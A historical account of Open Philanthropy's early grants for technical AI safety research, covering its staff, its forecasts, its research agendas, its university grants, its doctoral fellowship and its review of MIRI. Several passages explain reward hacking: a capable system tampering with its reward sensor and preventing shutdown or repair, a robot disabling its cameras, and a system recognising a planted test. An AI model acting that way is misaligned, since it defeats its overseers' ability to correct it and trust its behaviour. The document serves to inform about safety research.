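# Open Philanthropy's early grants for technical AI safety research, 2015 to 2019

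## Who ran the program, why it began and what research it sought

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organization in San Francisco funded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2015 it began to fund technical research on AI safety, which tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm as they grow more capable. Over the next four years it made safety grants to professors and doctoral students in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). It also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did theoretical work, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Few other funders supported such research. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists the program among its achievements and claims that it "jumpstarted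 the field of AI safety and security".

### The organization and its people

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programs that could expand. By 2011 Karnofsky was also thinking about ideas that would never fit that framework. Late that year GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, launched a partnership called GiveWell Labs to explore them. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to the EA Forum's article on its history. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports that the project recommended over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. The project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

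Legally, Open Philanthropy only recommended grants. Good Ventures usually paid for the earliest ones itself, but from mid-2015 most of the money came from a donor-advised fund, in which a separate organization holds the money and decides whether to follow the recommendation. The decision that mattered was made earlier, inside Open Philanthropy, through steps that Helen Toner described in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. The grant investigator, usually the program officer for the subject, first gathered basic information about the reasons for the grant, its size, other possible funders and what could go wrong. The investigator then asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that applicants would not spend weeks on a proposal Open Philanthropy would refuse. The two sides settled the details only after that. According to the post's original wording, the final recommendation required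 the agreement of both Tuna, Open Philanthropy's president, and Karnofsky, its executive director.

How closely Tuna and Karnofsky reviewed grants depended on how far they trusted the investigator. By March 2017, their rule was that they had to understand and accept the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could be grants they could easily imagine accepting if they knew more. The officer could decide on the last 10%, subject to some basic checks. Toner defended having few decision-makers by arguing that a case has to be simple if many people must understand it. She also wrote that a grant needed neither a strong track record nor an established evidence base. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy had also stopped writing in detail about every grant, so its public reasoning is fullest for the large or controversial ones.

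The AI work depended heavily on a few people. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, worked on it full-time. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, and at the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, and had been a research associate of MIRI. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, had also come from the Oxford institute. According to the notice for *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020), he had built up Open Philanthropy's grants for scientific research. He was still the program officer for science in 2016, but he led the investigation of several of the main AI grants. Karnofsky also spent significant time on the subject.

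For technical judgment, the three relied on a few machine learning researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of his, relatively junior, and not a representative sample of their field. But he thought they were at its cutting edge, and they would talk with him for as long as he liked, which most eminent professors would not.

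### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had known the argument for worrying about AI since 2007 but had remained unpersuaded for years. He first heard it from people in the circle around MIRI and in what later became effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He understood the basic logic that a very powerful system need not have goals that match human values, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the argument. He took this as a sign that computer scientists had good counterarguments and did not bother to state them.

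In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI, in which he guessed at why AI researchers might dismiss the risk. He suggested that future AI might work as a tool that analyzes and reports while people decide what to do, rather than as an agent that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. He began to doubt this guess after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley, publicly agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky also didn't see any of the critics who were AI researchers use the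 tool argument. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and he thought it might produce agents more easily than tools.

He concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts. That is a fair inference from the silence he had met with, but it meant he had no outside experts to check his own advisors against.

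### The argument of May 2016

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether money can help). In May 2016, Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and announced that his senior colleagues would spend more time on the subject that year than on any other.

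Karnofsky's case for importance depended on what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a development could meet in any of three ways: AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that drives such a change; it could do, at similar cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of all wages in 2016; or an AI-centered technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the change. Neither definition requires a system to resemble a human mind or to match people at everything.

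He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would confirm that figure, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He relied little on surveys. In the one he considered most useful, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had replied off the cuff. He gave more weight to an exercise in which Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three other early-career researchers listed the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. It was not clear that the list was very long. Many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together,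 the six researchers' views supported an estimate of 10% or more.

The forecast rested heavily on six people and on unrecorded conversations, and Karnofsky said he could not expect it to convince outsiders. He said it would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the people who drew it up had made more pessimistic guesses. Without the 10% forecast, he would still have kept AI as a focus area, but at a lower priority.

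He worried most about two kinds of catastrophe, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant an authoritarian government, a terrorist group or some other power-seeker getting hold of technology that AI had made possible. Accidents meant a capable system pursuing a goal its programmers had specified badly, or failing in circumstances unlike those of its training, in ways testing had not revealed. He guessed that an accidental global catastrophe was not very likely, since people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He focused less on job losses because he expected them to arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and draw more attention from others.

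Open Philanthropy could more easily argue that the field was neglected. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's short 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky's post has the same title). Elon Musk had given $10 million for a grant competition at the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. By 2016 Musk was putting his effort into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He was less sure that the funding gap would last, because several rich AI laboratories had said they wanted to help.

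His main reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and methods might change so much by then that anything done in 2016 would be useless. This objection weakened for two reasons. First, if AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, existing methods were much more likely to be relevant in that scenario, which was also the one with the highest stakes for a funder in 2016. Second, his talks with researchers had turned up technical problems that looked worth working on whatever the timing. The 2015 review had included a harder version of the worry, that early efforts add little because other people will do the important work anyway once the danger is near and easier to understand. Open Philanthropy replied that a mature research effort takes years to build and might have to exist before the technology does. That reply supports training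 people more strongly than it supports any particular line of research, and the program later reflected this.

Before publishing, Karnofsky and his colleagues sought out critics. They asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers whom they did not already know well, and held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and came away slightly more positive. Karnofsky gave this little weight, because a few prominent researchers who were probably skeptical had declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had never spent much time on the question. His reservations included the risk of an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced what he already believed. He also feared that publicity about AI risk could do harm by leading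 to crude press coverage and premature regulation, and by turning researchers against the whole subject.

### Which problems to work on

The 2015 review contains an early version of the research agenda, drawn from Amodei and Steinhardt. They wanted systems that learn values from people instead of having them hand-coded, that can tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones, that people can understand, that keep working when the context changes, and that have better user interfaces. Karnofsky kept most of this in his May 2016 list and added formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), theoretical work on the properties a powerful system should have, and a set of challenges from Christiano's writings on alignment. He also included the problem of keeping a reinforcement learning system from taking control of its own reward, which he explained for readers without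 a technical background.

Karnofsky started from a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. The program chooses controller inputs, receives the game score as its reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more. Inside the game, it can raise its score only by playing better. A much more capable system acting in the real world, with its reward coming from a physical sensor, could instead alter the sensor so that it always reports the maximum. No other behavior can earn more, so this is a correct solution under the learning procedure. The total reward keeps growing for as long as the system runs, so the solution also includes preventing anyone from switching the system off or repairing the sensor. A weaker system would never find this strategy, so the method could pass every test and then fail after deployment. Karnofsky wanted researchers to develop reinforcement learning systems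 that pursue a real goal in the world, even though they can observe that goal only indirectly.

A month later his advisors published a fuller agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents in machine learning and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, and its designers cannot list every such object in advance.
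- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess should not be able to earn it by shutting off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn what people want (throw out the candy wrapper, keep the cellphone) although they have time to check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
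- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it should recognize that the setting has changed.

The sensor example is an extreme case of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues thought it particularly hard to prevent because any reward, even the score of a board game, has to exist in some physical device that a system might reach. One partial remedy they discussed was to cap the reward, but that would not stop a robot from switching off its cameras. Designers could also reward a system according to the future states its plans would lead to, so that a plan to overwrite the reward scores badly before the system carries it out. Or they could deliberately leave a vulnerability and shut the system down if it exploits it, though a capable enough system might recognize the test. Amodei and colleagues called these approaches preliminary,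 and for each problem they proposed small experiments that a graduate student could start on.

That practicality was deliberate. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that earlier discussion of AI risk had been mostly hypothetical, and described the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. A researcher could work on them without accepting any claims about superintelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in a short blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, and the paper in turn thanked Dewey, Beckstead and Karnofsky for discussions. His endorsement shows what research the funder wanted, but given these ties, it provides little independent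 evidence that these were the right problems.

By 2017 Dewey had narrowed the agenda to reward learning and reliability, which he named as the most important areas for AI alignment in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience (Dewey 2017). AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers or operators intend. It is easy to give a system a measurable goal, such as the amount of money in a bank account, but most of what people care about has no such measure. Reward learning research therefore looks for ways a system can learn a complex goal from people, and act cautiously when it is unsure of that goal and the consequences could be large. Dewey was enthusiastic about a new joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind in which a system learned from people's ratings of its behavior.

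Reliability is a concern because a system trains on a narrow set of situations and is then used in others, including some that an adversary has designed to fool it. Dewey showed a picture of a panda, altered to make an image classifier misidentify it, as a simple example of how fragile the popular methods were. Most of the five problems of 2016 fit fairly well under these two headings. Side effects, reward hacking and oversight fall under reward learning, and distributional shift falls under reliability.

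Interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a trained model, became a third topic on the list that Open Philanthropy offered to applicants for its doctoral fellowship. Open Philanthropy reasoned that it could help researchers see how a system may fail, and could let a supervisor check whether the goal a system has learned would lead to good behavior. The list mentions Anthropic, which did not exist before 2021, so this wording dates from that year or later. The idea was older, since Amodei and Steinhardt had included understandable systems in their 2015 list. The 2016 paper mentioned transparency only as a related subject that it did not cover.

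### Why field building came first

Dewey judged possible work by asking whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a person can, arrived within about 20 years. He repeated Karnofsky's forecast with a fixed date, more than 10% by 2036, so that the deadline would not move later every year. Dewey thought Open Philanthropy's money could make the most difference if AI came that soon, though using the test did not require believing that it would.

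Dewey's main aim was field building, which meant increasing the number and quality of people working on AI safety. He thought transformative AI was much more likely to turn out well if a community of specialists, including some of the best machine learning researchers, had existed for years and its members had long been criticizing one another's work than if it came as a surprise and hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about it. He also argued that doctoral students were among the people who could gain expertise fastest, because they already had most of the necessary skills. Someone who started a doctorate in 2017 would finish well before 2036.

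Dewey also favored building the field because it was uncertain how hard alignment would be. Some researchers told Open Philanthropy that alignment would mostly be solved in the course of making AI useful, while others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach. Most were somewhere in between. If the optimists were right, Open Philanthropy would have built a field that was less necessary than it had feared, which Dewey found acceptable.

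Karnofsky also argued that growing the field would provide feedback. A funder who wants to affect the long-term future cannot repeat the experiment and compare results, but it can count researchers and see which grants bring in more of them. He granted that growth might be the wrong strategy but said that it at least gave him something to track. I think most readers would agree that this is the weakest part of his reasoning, since a field can grow while its members work on things that reduce no risk. Karnofsky partly anticipated this problem, writing that supporting a growing field could prove valuable even if the particular projects did not, but that it would work best if the people in it were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

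Dewey knew he could find people for alignment research in university machine learning departments, whereas he did not know where to look for people in AI policy. The difficulty was that students needed professors who could supervise them, professors needed students who wanted to work on these problems, and both needed workshops where they could present the results. He also found his research interests a little unusual and hard to explain, so he preferred to talk at length with each professor before deciding what to fund.

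## Grants to professors and doctoral students, 2015 to 2019

### An open competition

Open Philanthropy began by adding money to the grant competition that the Future of Life Institute ran in 2015 with Musk's donation. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy regarded the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and its staff took part well before deciding to contribute. Howie Lempel, then the program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered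 among the strongest.

The contribution also let the institute fund short projects. Musk's money had to go out in equal parts over three years, so a project that lasted only one or two years would have left some of it unspent. Lempel also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases by spreading the money over three years.

The 37 winning teams worked on very different problems, according to the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Christiano proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted, as a compromise between constant human control and a machine that pursues a goal with no oversight. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people always act optimally, so they could infer the wrong preferences for someone who procrastinates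 or plans badly. Thomas Dietterich planned to develop algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not anticipated, act cautiously and ask people for help. Other teams studied legal liability, autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million for a strategy center at Oxford.

Many of the people involved already knew one another. Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, was a friend and former coworker of Beckstead, who took part in the decision to contribute. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also disclosed that one applicant was a paid advisor to Open Philanthropy, and that the executive director of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. An outside panel chose the winners in 2015, which limited the influence of such ties, but Open Philanthropy's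 later grants had no such panel.

The competition also failed to attract some of the researchers Open Philanthropy most wanted. The institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered dropping out because such small grants hardly justified the work of applying. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were absent from the second round. Open Philanthropy thought the limited budget might partly explain why the winning projects included so little deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that was then driving most progress in AI.

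### The review of April 2017

The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, so its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) examines what the extra money changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The count of eight is uncertain because the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets.

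Amodei's place on the review panel had a more visible effect. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten of them advanced, probably because of his support. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected another four, and the remaining two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy largely credited itself with the four grants. It also took them as a sign that having Amodei on the panel was useful. That is reasonable, but the grants do not show that his choices were better than the proposals they displaced.

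Dewey also reviewed the whole list. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more were promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organizations in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Another six were for policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy probably would not have chosen. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because he had not examined the projects in depth, but they suggest that he was enthusiastic about only around a third of the list. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended, but these counts don't measure whether the grantees had changed what they worked on.

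Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned that researchers might describe their proposals as safety research and then do what they would have done anyway, but it gave no count of such cases. Small grants probably made the problem worse. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. A professor could not hire someone to start a new line of research with that amount, but could easily spend it on existing work.

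Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth the substantial amount of time he spent on it.

### Grants built on personal contact

By 2017 Dewey was making what he called "relationship-based grants", which took even more time. He had long conversations with professors to explain Open Philanthropy's unusual interests. These conversations also made professors less likely to present old projects as new ones, which is harder to do after weeks of discussing with a funder which problems matter and why.

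Dewey's grant to Percy Liang, a machine learning professor at Stanford, shows how this worked. In March 2017 Liang received a $25,000 planning grant to pay for his time on Open Philanthropy's investigation. He described the problems he wanted to work on, why they were important and how he might make progress. Two technical advisors reviewed his description and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of what he wrote. In May Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. The money supported about three graduate students, and Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work.

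Liang proposed to choose from four topics: defending machine learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, verifying that a system's code does what it should, getting systems to detect when their outputs may be wrong, and giving them goals in ordinary language. He thought he could make measurable progress on these, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to check. Open Philanthropy did not try to settle its disagreements with him in advance. Liang had already persuaded Dewey that one line of research Dewey had doubted was valuable, and Open Philanthropy could easily imagine him changing its mind again.

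Open Philanthropy planned to follow up closely with Liang, through an in-depth discussion every six months and an informal one about once a month if both sides had time. That could mean about 50 conversations over the four years. Dewey told his 2017 audience only that AI was taking "a lot of our senior staff time". With one full-time program officer, Open Philanthropy could not have followed many grants this closely, whereas the 2015 competition had supported 37 teams at once.

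Dewey also tried a cheaper way of getting professors to think about alignment. Open Philanthropy invited grantees and possible grantees to a workshop and asked them to give talks on the subject. Dewey was pleased that the professors quickly took up the problems and that their ideas, though still close to their own fields, came nearer to what he thought alignment might require.

Open Philanthropy later renewed Liang's support with $1,500,000 over three years. He also received $2,937,000 to lead a project measuring how good AI agents are at cyberattacks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, that grant came through an open request for proposals, so the funder had not permanently stopped using open competitions.

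### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Open Philanthropy began making grants through direct conversations before it finished reviewing the competition. In August 2016, after several discussions with Stuart Russell, it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell led the center with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. They planned to work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior, using sources such as text and video. They also wanted to study how a system should handle goals that depend on vague terms like "health", and how it should interpret inconsistent human values.

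Open Philanthropy supported the center largely because of Russell, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who focused as much on the risks it cared about. It hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make safety research a normal part of machine learning, let people already in the field spend more time on it, and give curious researchers somewhere to learn about it. Its unfinished study of how philanthropists build academic fields also suggested that successful efforts very often included new centers.

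Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He had already committed most of this money, or soon would, and did not plan to announce a center without substantially more. He had also applied for a National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. Russell's account of his funding is better evidence that the grant made a difference than Open Philanthropy had for most of its university grants, although it is still an applicant's account. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the center could spend in its first year.

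Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field. According to Prieto (2022), *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, investigators usually scored such forecasts themselves when a grant came up for renewal. Of the organization's 1,345 forecasts that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false by March 2022. Prieto published totals and a few examples, but not the result for the center. That result would not be very informative, since a single 50% forecast is equally accurate whichever way it turns out. It would have been more useful to know how much the center was spending and which advisor was judging its reputation.

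Open Philanthropy kept funding the center. It added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the center. In 2021 it renewed its support for five years. The renewal totaled $11,955,246, including a revision in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This was more than twice the original grant. Open Philanthropy expected the center to use the money to expand its research and train more students. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but the public explanation does not describe any research that had persuaded it.

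### Montreal and Berkeley

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, or Mila. Of this, $1.6 million was for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. The other $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The institute already had plenty of money, so Open Philanthropy asked how much more the professors could use productively for safety research and gave them that amount.

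Many of the best machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's lab before moving on to other universities or companies, so students who took up safety there might carry it elsewhere. Bengio had proposed several lines of research, but he and his students were free to choose others. Some technical advisors had reservations about his plan. Open Philanthropy (2017) was not especially worried, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree, and it would have thought the grant worthwhile even if Bengio had done exactly what he proposed. It planned to visit Montreal for several days and to talk with him after six months and then every year. It also decided that in 2020 it would probably not renew the grant if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on research it did not find promising.

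Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks from AI, but the timing does not support crediting the grant. He began to speak out prominently in 2023, six years after the grant and a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which changed many researchers' expectations. Open Philanthropy chose him partly because his views on safety already overlapped significantly with its own, though it may have helped to keep him interested.

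Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley professors who work on robots, received $1,450,016 in October 2017 for a four-year project. Each planned to spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes the subject as "objective misspecification", which means giving a robot a goal that differs from what its designers want. The robot may then misbehave in obvious or subtle ways. Dragan was also one of Russell's colleagues at the center, and her laboratory later received another $775,000.

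In December 2019 Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, received $1,111,000 over three years. The money was to fund students working on robustness, on how systems can learn values, and on how to combine different people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, which reproduces the funder's text. The short public rationale does not mention his role as a technical advisor or his friendship with Karnofsky. As a doctoral student, Steinhardt had organized a workshop on safety at a major machine learning conference in 2016, with money from the Future of Life Institute's competition, and three years later he was training students of his own. His career looks like a success for field building, though the grants helped a committed researcher do more rather than bringing in a new one, since he was already advising funders on AI safety when the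 program began.

University research was a small part of the AI budget. The grants to Mila, Liang, and Levine and Dragan came to about $5.2 million in 2017. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million for AI that year, including $30 million for OpenAI. He also reported that staff had finished an internal review of the AI grants' impact and the lessons learned, and might publish a summary. In 2023, people involved in the program still disagreed about how much academic research had contributed to alignment, and some thought Open Philanthropy had become too reluctant to fund professors.

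### The fellowship for doctoral students

Until 2018 Open Philanthropy supported students mostly through their professors. Dewey wanted to fund some students directly because he expected many of the best ideas to come from people who had started thinking about safety early and had been free to explore, and this led to the Open Phil AI Fellowship. According to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it provided $40,000 a year for living expenses, $10,000 a year for research expenses, and tuition and fees, all through the fifth year of the doctorate. Students could apply from any country, and UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) adds that they could be working on any topic in AI.

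More than 180 people applied for the first class of fellowships, and seven received them. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists the criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. The class cost about $1,245,000 over five years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants, for about $2,325,000. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year because it wanted them to form a community as well as do research.

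Some of the doctoral students were already working on problems close to Open Philanthropy's priorities. Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, wanted to prove that machine learning systems would stay reliable under attack. Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that could learn by trial and error without doing anything unsafe, and Ruth Fong tried to explain what happens inside neural networks. Smitha Milli, whom Dragan co-advised, studied how a system can learn what people prefer when they behave irrationally. Other students' work had little obvious connection with safety. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks up to trillions of parameters.

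The fellows' careers have been just as varied. Raghunathan and Max Simchowitz became professors at Carnegie Mellon, Chris Maddison at Toronto and Lydia Liu at Princeton. Julius Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, a company that builds AI models people can interpret. Brown went to OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before they answer, while Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Both are much better known for making AI more capable than for making it safer. Open Philanthropy had accepted that this might happen when it let fellows decide which research would do the most good.

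The fellowship probably had little effect on whether these people succeeded. They were among the strongest students in their field, several had already won best-paper awards, and most would have found other funding. It might have changed which problems they chose, and the natural way to find out would be to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed selection. The rise in applications is weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy picked ten fellows for the 2020 class from more than 380 applicants, about twice as many applicants as in either of the first two years, but machine learning as a whole was also growing fast.

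## The review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its renewals

Open Philanthropy could judge professors and doctoral students partly by their reputation in machine learning, but not MIRI, which worked outside universities on problems few academics studied. MIRI had started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly publicized the dangers of advanced AI. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund a larger program.

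### What MIRI was trying to do

Most of MIRI's research was on what it called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to find a complete, principled theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained the motive by describing an experiment in which a search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more capable system could surprise its designers in more dangerous ways, so Soares and Fallenstein thought testing would never be enough and designers also needed to know exactly what problem the system was solving and why its methods should work.

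MIRI compared its research to work on computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that, but the idea helped programmers understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general. Its researchers studied how an agent can model a world that includes the agent itself, what makes a decision good, and how to reason about systems smarter than oneself. They also studied logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

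Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to figure out which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

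*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the problem. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have to be certain of the claim before calculating a single digit. A sensible person who had not done the calculation would give the claim a probability of about 10%. MIRI wanted a theory that gives answers like this and improves them as the reasoner thinks for longer.

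Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that formal logic was the easiest setting in which to study a reasoner with limited time to think. He did not expect anyone to build practical AI out of logic.

### The review of 2016

Beckstead led the investigation, with a lot of help from Dewey. MIRI sent them five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy: three finished papers, a draft and an unpublished result. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have worked on.

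Two of the four technical advisors reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep the unpublished result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end of the review, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

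According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers mostly found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it could support. It was much less sure of the second conclusion than the first. But the advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

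The advisors also tried to estimate MIRI's productivity. They thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced all the reviewed work in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The estimate was a little unfair to MIRI because the sample favored recent hires and left out most of MIRI's work. The reviewers also never saw a game theory paper that Soares had suggested. He thought it had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, a better chance than any paper in the sample. Still, MIRI had picked the five papers in the sample as some of its best recent work.

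Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records the reviewers' criticisms. One of the papers, "Inductive Coherence", gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. An outside reviewer pointed out that the method's running time grew double-exponentially, and suspected that anyone who stopped it early could not tell how close the estimate was to the final answer. The same reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". An advisor objected that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. This advisor preferred research on real systems, such as a recent fix for a reinforcement learning algorithm whose estimates were consistently too optimistic.

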